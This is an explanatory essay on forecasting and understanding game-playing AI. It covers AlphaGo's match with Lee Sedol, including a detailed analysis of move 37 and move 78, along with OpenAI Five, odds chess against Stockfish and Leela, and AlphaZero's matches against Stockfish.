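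A forecaster who doesn't know which player is stronger can still expect a one-sided match. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that AlphaGo would win 90 per cent of its games against Lee or that Lee would win 90 per cent. He would give each side a 50 per cent chance in the first game, just as if the players were equal. But he would put the chance of one side winning all five games at 59 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for equal players.

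A forecaster might start by assuming that AlphaGo and Lee Sedol are equally likely to be the stronger player, and that the stronger player has a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. After AlphaGo wins the first two games, the forecaster should think AlphaGo is 81 times as likely as Lee to be the stronger player (0.9² against 0.1²). He should then give AlphaGo a 99 per cent chance of winning the five-game match, and Lee a 28 per cent chance of winning at least one of the three remaining games.

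The real crowds' forecasts moved in much the same way. The forecast on Good Judgment Open was 98 per cent for AlphaGo when the question closed after two games. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* ended at 25 per cent, from 73 forecasters, and Lee then won the fourth game. His win does not show that the forecast was bad, because an event with a 25 per cent chance happens one time in four.

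By January 2017 AlphaGo had beaten many leading professionals in fast online games. In Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), 181 forecasters put the chance of a human win at 1 per cent, and no human won that year. Professionals and crowds had disagreed by a factor of ten or more about who would win, but within a year hardly anybody disputed that AlphaGo would.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

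The public could not forecast AlphaStar's first matches against professionals because DeepMind held them in private, in December 2018. AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0 each, and DeepMind announced the results the following month. That left only one live game to forecast, against Komincz, and AlphaStar was the clear favorite after winning all ten private games.

Komincz won the game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as a human player does. AlphaStar's record had been earned by earlier versions, which played under easier conditions because they could take in everything visible on the map at once.

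On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played in public against a team with professional experience for the first time. OpenAI had chosen five players from the top 0.05 per cent, four of whom had played professionally. The program had only begun to beat amateur teams in June, and OpenAI described the match beforehand as a test of whether the program had any hope of reaching the level of top professionals.

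A game of Dota 2 begins with a draft, in which the teams choose their heroes. Some heroes work well together and some counter others, so the draft can put a good team at a disadvantage before play starts. OpenAI Five's network estimated its probability of winning at any moment, and the developers used these estimates for drafting. They created an opening frame for each of the 11 million possible match-ups, recorded the network's estimate for each, and wrote a tree search that used the estimates to pick heroes in response to the other team's choices.

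So here the program itself forecast the winner, before play started. OpenAI (2018) published the estimates with the results:

| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Its estimated chance of winning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program | 95% | Won in 21:37 |
| 2 | The program | 76.2% | Won in 24:53 |
| 3 | The audience, trying to make it lose | 2.9% | Lost in 35:47 |

Human observers had thought the first match-up was about even. In the third game, the estimate rose to 17 per cent at one point before the program lost.

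The side favoured by the estimates won in all three games. Three games are too few to show whether 95 per cent was more accurate than 80. Even if the estimates were perfectly accurate, all three favourites would win only about 70 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971). The difference between the estimates and the human observers' views is more informative. The observers knew the heroes from years of play, but OpenAI Five had played these match-ups far more often than any person could.

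The estimates, like those of AlphaGo's value network, came from self-play and included no information about the five human opponents. In the third game, the program played the same people on the same afternoon, but a different set of heroes changed it from a strong favourite to a side with almost no chance of winning.

Seventeen days later, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that OpenAI Five had lost both of its games against top teams at The International, the game's world championship, though it had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. The opponents were much stronger than in early August, a third party had chosen the line-ups, and the developers had removed the last major restriction on the game. A forecast based on the August wins would therefore have relied on results from an easier contest.

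### Playing without a queen

In chess, giving odds means that the stronger player starts with pieces missing. In 2023 an amateur rated roughly 1,100 played such games against Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. Without odds, the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would win one game in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost 1 game out of 10 |
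| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win some 30 games later |
| Knight | Lost all of a few games |

With an extra queen, the amateur tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every chance. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5 and a bishop or knight 3, the amateur began with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, a proportionally bigger advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because a rook spends the opening shut in its corner, and until it got out, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

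The amateur took this as a reply to those who say that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. A far weaker player can expect to win with a large enough advantage in resources, but the result of the experiment also depended on which engine was giving the odds.

Stockfish looks for the move that works best against the strongest reply. When it is a queen down, every line loses against the strongest reply, and it can't reliably tell which lines a human would find hard. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, learn to do this. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. He and a fellow developer explain in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the network trains on games in which one side starts with pieces missing and the other is a network that imitates humans. The two never swap colours, so the network learns how to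 play with missing pieces for one side and what mistakes humans make for the other.

The search also had to change. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that more searching made the earlier versions better at odds chess only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary top engines and got worse. A deep search finds the answer to every trap, including answers no human would see, so the engine stops setting traps. The new method keeps the simulated opponent at roughly human strength however long the search runs. It added about 150 rating points against people online.

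By late 2025, a human needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master to break even in fast games against Leela playing without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The amateur had won nearly every game against Stockfish when it played without its queen. Any difference in time limits could hardly explain a gap of over a thousand rating points. Someone who knew only that both engines were far better than any human at chess could not have predicted which of them would lose to a weak club player.

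Time matters too, as the Jerusalem tournament itself showed. On 29 November 2025, club players and masters played 31 games against Leela without one of its rooks, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Prize money gave them a reason to try. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is a score of 22 out of 31, or 71 per cent. Read backwards, the Elo formula turns 71 per cent into a lead of 155 points, and adding this to the opponents' average of 2,166 gives a performance rating of 2,321. Leela Chess Zero compares this with games at the same handicap against some of the world's best grandmasters:

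| Time for the human | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
| 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

Leela played fast in both cases, so the difference of almost 600 points comes mainly from how long the humans could think. A forecaster who used the engine's 2,909 rating to predict slow games would have badly underrated the humans.

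The engine's performance rating in Jerusalem also depended on its opponents. It was 2,417 against titled players, higher than against the whole field. Kaufman attributes this to draws by repetition, which the engine often allows when the opening has gone badly for it. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. The Elo formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that a player's strength is the same against every opponent.

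In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games with a queen against Leela's knight. The engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. Several others did not come out ahead even though their ratings were higher than the engine's performance in the challenge. Even ratings earned at a similar speed therefore overestimated how well humans would do in a kind of game they had never learned to play.

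Larger collections of games can be unrepresentative. The odds engines had played over a million games by December 2025, but mostly against volunteers. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that these results may overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, people who keep losing find it interesting and continue, and many copy the engine's fast pace even though they have time to think.

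The forecast for a grandmaster who starts a knight ahead of a chess engine has reversed within a few years. Komodo Dragon, a strong conventional engine, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three such matches against grandmasters, with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds per move. At the same handicap and speed, an early Leela odds network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Both engines were already far better at chess than any human, which would have given the same forecast for both. Only the games could show that the grandmasters were favourites against Komodo Dragon and underdogs against the Leela network.

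## How AlphaGo came to play move 37

AlphaGo played move 37 on 10 March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Playing black, it moved first, so this was its nineteenth stone, and most of the board was still empty. Go players number the lines of the board from the nearest edge inwards and have firm views on what each line is good for. A stone on the third line secures territory along the edge, while one on the fourth line secures less but helps more in later fights in the middle of the board.

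Lee had a white stone on the fourth line, near the right edge. AlphaGo placed its stone diagonally next to it, on the side facing the centre. This sketch leaves out all the other stones:

| 6th line | 5th line | 4th line | 3rd line | 2nd line | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | White | | | |
| | Black 37 | | | | |

Players call this a shoulder hit. The Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃* (2026), describes it as a way to hold down an opponent's influence before it grows. White usually pushes along the edge and Black extends alongside, which gives White territory and Black a wall facing the centre.

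Players normally aim a shoulder hit at a stone on the third line. White then gains about two points of territory, on the two lines beneath, with each stone he adds. A shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone gives him about three, which human players thought was too much. *Move 37*, by letranconghung, summarizes the classical view that a stone on the fifth line is too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence.

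Move 37 fit with some earlier moves that had also looked odd. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board, where professionals would have extended first, and built a position at the top. At move 15, it played a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart, much earlier than professionals do. Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, on the day of the game, that move 29 and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the whole plan work, and that AlphaGo even ended up with 10 points of territory there.

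*Trí tuệ nhân tạo đã thông minh đến mức nào* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet, says that about 100 moves later, the stone from move 37 stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Even if that is right, AlphaGo didn't have to foresee the later fights. It only needed a good estimate of how often Black wins from such positions, and a stone that close to the centre can be useful in many different fights.

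### Error or good move?

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, was commentating on the official English broadcast. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Google Arts & Culture quotes one of the match commentators as saying "I think we're seeing an original move" while he checked his screens for a mistake. It was reasonable to suspect a wrong entry because, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, was placing the program's stones on the real board by hand.

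Other professionals may have laughed at move 37. Shenoute (2016), in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, passed on a rumour that Gu Li, a leading Chinese player, and some colleagues had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. Shenoute asked whether it was the shoulder hit, but nobody in that exchange seems to have known.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) retells the scene from the documentary film about the match. Lee says in the film that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." At the press conference after the game, he said he was "quite speechless" and had never felt that he was leading. Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in October, later told Google Arts & Culture that the move goes against all conventional teaching.

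AlphaGo's surprising move doesn't seem to have made the people watching more confident that it would win, though it should have if AlphaGo was much stronger than they were. The commentators first thought the move was a mistake and then thought it was original, but even late in the game they could not say who was ahead. AlphaGo's own estimate of its chance of winning rose steadily through the second half. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said afterwards that the team had not been very confident towards the end, because the professionals kept changing their minds. So the team could see AlphaGo's estimate but still gave some weight to experts who were weaker than the program.

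AlphaGo's record up to 10 March gave the commentators some reason for doubt. It had won all five formal games against Fan Hui and one against Lee, but Silver and colleagues report that Fan won two of the five informal, faster games he played in the same week of October. Not every odd move by AlphaGo was brilliant. Later, in the last game against Lee, it made what the British Go Association calls a clear mistake in the bottom right corner, which Redmond thought lost it about five points.

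### How AlphaGo learned

In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, which played Fan Hui, the policy network learned to imitate people from 160,000 online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. For each position, training raised the probability that the network gave to the human's move. This took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Depending on the network's size, its first choice matched the human's move in 55 to 57 per cent of positions it had not seen. The developers also trained a much cruder policy that matched only 24 per cent but could pick a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times as fast.

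Self-play improved a copy of this network over 1.28 million games in a single day. The only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, training made the winner's moves a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.

The developers trained the value network last. They initially used complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error on new positions was about twice its error on those it had trained on. They solved this by generating 30 million new games and training the network on one position from each.

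In each of these games, the imitating network played both sides up to a randomly chosen point. The computer then made one move completely at random, and the improved network played the game to its end. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move, so every position it trained on included a stone placed at random.

Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, pointed out that self-play might never have explored moves like the shoulder hit, in which case AlphaGo would not have learned their value. The improved network might indeed have avoided them. But with 30 million random moves spread over the whole board, the value network must have been trained on many positions with stones where people don't normally put them.

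Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with priors from the imitating network than with priors from the stronger copy, presumably because humans consider a varied set of promising moves while the stronger copy concentrates on the one it rates best. AlphaGo's search therefore started from priors based on human play, and these gave the shoulder hit a very low probability.

### How the search could reach the move

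The rule that decides where the next simulation starts contains a constant, c, which was set to 1 in the earlier example with moves A, B and C:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is again the move's average result so far, P is its prior, N is the number of simulations, and n is the number of those that started with this move. A larger c makes the search spend more time on moves it has examined little. Silver and colleagues used c = 5.

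Suppose that a move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and that AlphaGo has run 100,000 simulations without trying it once. Its bonus is then

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.16

Q runs from −1 to +1, so a bonus of 0.16 is worth 8 percentage points of winning probability. A favourite with a prior of 50 per cent and 60,000 simulations would have a bonus of only 0.013. The neglected move gets its first simulation when its score overtakes the favourite's.

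How long this takes depends on how good the favourite looks. In the table, an untried move is assumed to start with a Q of 0, an even chance of winning, and the favourite's small bonus is left out.

| Favourite's average result | Same figure as a chance of winning | Simulations before the unlikely move gets a look |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 52.5% | 10,000 |
| +0.10 | 55% | 40,000 |
| +0.20 | 60% | 160,000 |
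| +0.30 | 65% | 360,000 |

Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, and in the first game it took more than a minute over each move. That is 600,000 positions a minute, so all the numbers in the table are plausible. On these assumptions, AlphaGo searches an unlikely move soonest when it rates no ordinary move highly, and the British Go Association describes game 2 as very even throughout.

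Bailey also wondered whether AlphaGo might never have examined the shoulder hit. Under the rule, an untried move's n stays at 0 while √N keeps growing, so a search without a time limit would eventually try every move. But a timed search may end before then.

Suppose the first simulation returns +0.15, against +0.10 for the favourite. The move's bonus halves to 0.08, but its score is now 0.23, so the next simulation goes to it as well. If its average stays at 0.15, nearly all further simulations will go to it, because it would stay ahead even without a bonus. But AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, so this move still has to overcome the favourite's lead of 60,000.

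The match program had two features that help a move the search comes to favor late. It searched longer whenever the move with the most simulations was not the one with the best average evaluation. It also kept the relevant part of its search from one turn to the next and continued searching while the opponent was thinking, so it may have begun to examine the shoulder hit before Lee played move 36.

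Bailey concludes that a high value must have outweighed the low prior, which follows from the rule. Bailey also argues that this value must have come from the value network, because the fast policy that plays games out to the end was trained only on human moves. This second claim is less certain, because a policy that would never choose the shoulder hit can still play sensibly once the stone is on the board, and Black may often win the games it plays out. AlphaGo gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the results of these games, and both may have favoured the move.

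The numbers in this example are illustrative. The constant comes from the 2015 version of AlphaGo, not the stronger version that played in Seoul. AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors, which can considerably change very small probabilities.

Even an exact copy of AlphaGo might not have played move 37 every time. The fast policy picks its moves at random, the networks are given the board in a randomly chosen rotation or mirror image, and many processors work in parallel, so no two searches are quite the same. If two moves are rated nearly equal, a second search may choose the other one. One of the program's creators, quoted on Wikipedia, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with", because the moves emerge from the training.

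### What "1 in 10,000" measured

According to Dean, DeepMind's engineers examined the program after the surprising move and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui gave the same number in 2019 and attributed it to AlphaGo's calculations. The estimate cannot come from the paper by Silver and colleagues, which appeared before the match.

Of the parts of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues describe, only the policies trained on human games give a probability that a human will play a particular move, and of these, the policy network supplied the priors. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore almost certainly that network's output for the shoulder hit. It is a forecast about players like those in the training data, who were strong players on an online server. More than a third of their games were handicap games. The figure did not come from surveying professionals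 or counting how often they had played such a move. Silver and colleagues report how often the network's first choice matched the human's move, but not whether humans play the moves it rated at 1 in 10,000 about that often.

The shoulder hit came after thirty-six stones, when about 325 points were empty. Picking one at random would give each a probability of about 1 in 325, and the network gave the move about a thirtieth of that. It had learned from human games that people avoid this kind of move.

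The figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move. The chance that AlphaGo would play it must have been far higher, since its search settled on it. A low prior probability only makes the search slower to explore a move, so AlphaGo played the shoulder hit in spite of its rarity among humans, not because of it.

### What experts and stronger programs made of it

In September 2016 DeepMind published Fan Hui's commentaries on all five games, with analysis by the top professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments during play, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). Fan later explained move 37 by saying that tradition and teaching do not constrain AlphaGo's decisions. An expert in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) similarly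 said that humans favour the sides and corners, and that AlphaGo has less of this bias, so its moves in the centre are harder to grasp. These remarks explain why people overlooked the move, but not why it was good.

KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, can be used to check how good move 37 was. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would first have exchanged another pair of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. But it rates some other moves about equally highly, and its estimate of who will win hardly changes over the next few moves. Lee's reply was KataGo's top choice.

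A recent KataGo policy network also gives the shoulder hit a prior of about 25 per cent before any search, roughly 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's network. The main difference is that KataGo learned from self-play, while AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games. A forecaster who knew only human games had almost no chance of guessing the move, but one trained on games between strong programs would have counted it among a few likely moves.

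These results do not fit the usual story that the move decided the game. Hassabis told Google Arts & Culture in 2019 that the move was critical in helping AlphaGo win, and Kyunghyang Shinmun repeated in 2026 that it had settled the result. But if both sides play perfectly, a player's own move can at best preserve his prospects, and the balance shifts only when somebody makes a mistake. A program's estimate can jump after a brilliant move, but only because the program had not predicted the move, and KataGo's estimate barely changes after move 37.

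So Lee must have lost the game somewhere else. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) says that AlphaGo outclassed him in the middle of the board. According to Shenoute, though, Kim Myungwan, another 9-dan professional, said during the game that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a particular fight at the top.

Ten years later, Hassabis still calls the move creative. His standard, from 2019, is that a creative move must be effective as well as original, since anyone can play an original move by playing at random. The shoulder hit meets that standard whether or not it won the game, because it was very unusual among humans and at least as good as the alternatives.

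### Why AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead

The commentators had trouble following the score partly because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory, so it would give up points for a safer win. Neither the value network nor the search tracked the margin, because training rewarded only wins.

Some of its slack moves may not have made its win any safer. When a player is far ahead, almost every sensible move wins. If AlphaGo estimates its chances of winning with two moves at 99.1 and 99.2 per cent, random variation in the search can decide between them, even if one of them loses three points. An observer can't tell such a move from one that deliberately gives up points for safety.

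The final margins are weak evidence of how safe the wins were. Only one of AlphaGo's five formal wins against Fan Hui was decided by counting, with a margin of 2.5 points. In game 2 against Lee, the British Go Association's match report puts Lee more than 10 points behind when he resigned, but its news item from the same day puts AlphaGo only a few points ahead. In the last game, Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned after 280 moves, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* recalls that the commentators had kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

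A two-point lead is almost certain to win if only small moves remain, but a ten-point lead may not be if half the board is still open. Commentators could therefore watch AlphaGo's lead shrink while its estimated chance of winning rose, without either assessment being wrong.

### Move 78

On 13 March Lee won the fourth game. The first 11 moves were the same as in game 2, so anyone with a record of that game could have guessed AlphaGo's opening. AlphaGo, again playing black, then built a large area in the centre. With move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two black ones there, and AlphaGo began to lose the area.

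Hassabis told the BBC that AlphaGo had given Lee Sedol's wedge in game 4 a vanishingly small probability. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum discussion, Uberdude reported that Hassabis had put the probability at less than 1 in 10,000, and guessed that the figure came from the policy network. If so, the two most famous moves of the match had similar priors, though AlphaGo found move 37 and missed the wedge.

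The selection rule suggests a reason. When AlphaGo chooses its own move, every simulation starts from the position on the board, so N quickly becomes large. An opponent's reply several moves ahead gets only the simulations that happen to reach it. If 1,000 of them do, an untried reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of about 0.016, a tenth of the figure for move 37. The search was therefore unlikely to try the wedge while AlphaGo was choosing the moves that led to it. AlphaGo could search longer while Lee was thinking about his move, but by then it could no longer avoid the position.

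Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87", its fifth move after the wedge (reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, 2016). Forum members disagreed about the cause. One blamed the program for not checking the sequence by exact calculation, and another replied that more thought at move 79 would hardly have helped, because the problem lay too deep in the search. According to IT Brew (2025), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled his plans for the next day so that the team could look for a bug, but they found none. The weakness was in what the program had learned and how it searched.

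Lee's move probably doesn't work against the best reply. According to an early post in the thread, Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee could not make it work if Black answered correctly. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went through the game carefully and was convinced by the next day that the move didn't work and had won only because AlphaGo answered it badly. Gu Li had called the move divine, and Koreans still call it that.

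Solomon at first suspected a bluff but changed his mind in the same forum discussion. He argued that a trick play gives up a better move in the hope that the opponent falls for it, and Lee had no better move to give up. Lee had picked the most complicated move, Solomon said, which was also the most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. On this reading, move 78 decided its game although it was theoretically unsound, whereas the sound move 37 changed little.

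AlphaGo evaluates an unexpected move by Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, exactly as it would evaluate the same move by a beginner, and the surprise itself does not lower its estimated chance of winning. A human baffled by one of Lee's moves will suspect that he has missed something and look harder, but nothing in the search that Silver and colleagues describe does this.

When the estimate did fall, AlphaGo began to play strange moves that lost points, and this time the observers who took them for mistakes were right. AlphaGo probably played them because its goal was to win by any margin. Losing by twenty points was no worse than losing by two, so it had no reason to save points and good reason to look for a move that might still win. The crude policy that played out its simulated games often failed to answer even simple threats, so a hopeless threat could seem to offer a slightly better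 chance than a solid move. Lee answered every threat, although he had used up his main time and played for nearly two hours in his last period of overtime, according to the American Go E-Journal. AlphaGo finally resigned, which the 2015 version did when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent.

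## AlphaZero's chess: what was new and what was rediscovered

AlphaGo's priors came from human games, so its developers could estimate how rarely a person would play move 37. In October 2017 they announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from the rules and from playing itself. AlphaZero followed in December and learned Go, chess and shogi in nearly the same way. It had no human games to copy, so comparing its chess with that of grandmasters gives some idea of which human habits suit the game and which are only convention.

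### Starting from random moves

AlphaZero's network starts with random settings, so it plays its first games more or less at random. Its only information about who was winning is the final result of each game, as determined by the rules.

That is enough for AlphaZero to start learning. If a simulation reaches checkmate, the search counts the real result instead of the network's estimate, so even the first, untrained version can find a checkmate one move away. Training then corrects the network's estimates of the positions just before such checkmates. Later searches can stop at one of those positions and treat it as won, so the network can learn about positions a few moves earlier. The policy network improves at the same time by learning to match the search.

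A program that always played its highest-ranked move would keep repeating the same few games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how a later training run avoided this. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. For each side's first 15 moves, it chose at random, giving each move a probability equal to its share of the simulations. It also added random noise to the priors, so the search occasionally tried a move that the network would have ignored.

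AlphaZero learned to improve only the result of the game, so it got no credit for capturing a queen or keeping its king safe. The version of Stockfish from that time evaluated a position by adding up scores for features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. If an active rook was worth more than two pawns in some position, AlphaZero could learn this from results, whereas Stockfish's developers had to write a rule that covered the case.

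AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and its training ended after nine. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" because of the hardware, in a statement Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many games as they did in four hours. DeepMind used the same general method for each game but trained a separate network for each, and as Plaat points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

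### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017 with 28 wins and 72 draws, but some experts questioned whether the match was fair. Romstad thought the settings had weakened Stockfish, and the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman objected that Stockfish had played without an opening book, a stored library of good opening moves. Nakamura called the match "dishonest", though he didn't think fairer conditions would have changed the winner (Klein, 2017, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*).

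DeepMind played a new match of 1,000 games in early 2018 and published it that December. The conditions answered most of the complaints:

| Complaint about 2017 | Conditions in 2018 |
|---|---|
| One minute for every move, so Stockfish could not save time for critical moments | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| 64 search threads, far more than anyone had tested properly, and only 1 GB of memory for positions already examined | 44 threads on 44 processor cores, with 32 GB |
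| A version of Stockfish that was a year old | The same version in the main match, and an extra match against the newest one, from January 2018 |
| No opening book | An extra match against a variant with a strong book |
| AlphaZero had much better hardware | Still different hardware, but extra matches in which AlphaZero had less time |

AlphaZero won the main match against Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that it also won the extra matches against the newer version of Stockfish and the version with an opening book. The main match followed the settings of a final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known competition between chess programs. Stockfish could now manage its own time, while AlphaZero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, spent a twentieth of its remaining time on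 each move.

AlphaZero won by a smaller margin in 2018 than in 2017. Its score fell from 64 per cent, a lead of 100 Elo points, to 57.45 per cent, a lead of about 52. Romstad had predicted that normal conditions would produce many more draws, and the share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent. The change in conditions may not explain all of this, because the 2018 AlphaZero was a newly trained program and strong players usually draw more when they have longer to think. Still, the critics seem to have been right that the 2017 conditions had inflated AlphaZero's margin, but wrong to doubt that it would win under normal ones.

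AlphaZero's unbeaten record in 2017 also meant less than it seemed to, because a program that loses 6 games in 1,000 has a 55 per cent chance of playing 100 games without a loss. DeepMind also played separate matches that year from the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero lost 24 of those 1,200 games. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that it did worst when it had to play Black from openings chosen by the championship's organisers. Some of these openings favour one side by design, and AlphaZero would not have chosen them.

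The hardware complaint is harder to settle. Nakamura compared the match to a supercomputer playing a laptop, but AlphaZero needed thousands of chips only for training. In the matches it ran on one machine with four of them, though these were still much better suited to neural networks than anything Stockfish could use. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long as AlphaZero. So if the special chips made AlphaZero no more than ten times as fast, it would also have won on an ordinary computer.

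With a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, AlphaZero examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Silver and colleagues suggest only that it "may" compensate by concentrating on the most promising lines. McGourty took the cautious wording as a sign that the program was something of a black box even to the people who built it.

### A knight down for twenty moves

One of the ten games that DeepMind published in 2017 shows most of the traits that made AlphaZero's style famous. Playing White, AlphaZero gave up a pawn on move 7 to get its pieces out quickly. This opening is named after the Soviet grandmaster Lev Polugaevsky, so a well-read human opponent would still have known the position.

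On move 15 AlphaZero, playing White, gave check with a knight on h6. Three moves later Stockfish pushed a pawn that cut the knight off from the bishop defending it. AlphaZero moved a rook to an open file instead of saving the knight, and the black king captured it. AlphaZero was now a knight and a pawn behind, with no quick way to win anything back. On move 20 it advanced the pawn at the edge of the board to open lines towards the exposed king.

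Its strangest move was on move 26, when it withdrew its queen to h1, in the corner of the board, where a queen usually has the fewest squares to move to. But from h1 the queen supported a bishop on the diagonal that crosses the whole board, and was also aimed up the edge of the board towards Black's king.

Stockfish made little use of its extra knight. Its remaining knight stood on its starting square until move 36, and the rook beside it never moved. AlphaZero captured that rook on move 39, twenty moves after giving up its own knight, and won the ending.

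The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave saw the same pattern in most of the wins he looked at. He told Doggers that Stockfish would evaluate its position as fine for about twenty moves, and then things went downhill very quickly. A program that counts pieces has to look far enough ahead to see the other side win the material back. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo at move 37, needs only a good estimate of how often such positions are won, so it can judge with fair confidence that a sacrifice is good without finding the move that will eventually justify it.

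AlphaZero continued to make sacrifices in 2018. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who studied its games with Natasha Regan for their book *Game Changer* (2019), counted seven pawn sacrifices in a single win. Demis Hassabis called that game "like chess from another planet", according to McGourty. For one move in another game, Silver and colleagues published AlphaZero's search at stages from 100 simulations to a million. AlphaZero considered advancing its c-pawn before it chose to advance its d-pawn. At 60,000 positions per second, a million simulations take about 17 seconds, so even a copy of AlphaZero might have predicted a different move if it had stopped early.

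### Old ideas at new prices

Sadler compared discovering AlphaZero's games to finding "the secret notebooks of some great player from the past". In *AlphaZero*, he and Regan describe the style in Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) as making its own pieces as active as possible and the opponent's as passive as possible, and giving up material early for gains that come much later. Human players had done all of this before, but AlphaZero does it more often and gives up more material.

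| Feature | Human precedent | What was unusual in AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up material for activity | Gambits are centuries old, and Garry Kasparov won many games this way | Several sacrifices in one game, with the return perhaps twenty moves away |
| Restricting enemy pieces | Aron Nimzowitsch taught it in the 1920s | It gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, to keep a piece shut in |
| Advancing the rook's pawn early | The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for it | It did so in many kinds of position and left the pawn near the enemy king for the rest of the game |
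| King safety | Every beginner learns it | It accepted positions that looked dangerous and defended them accurately |

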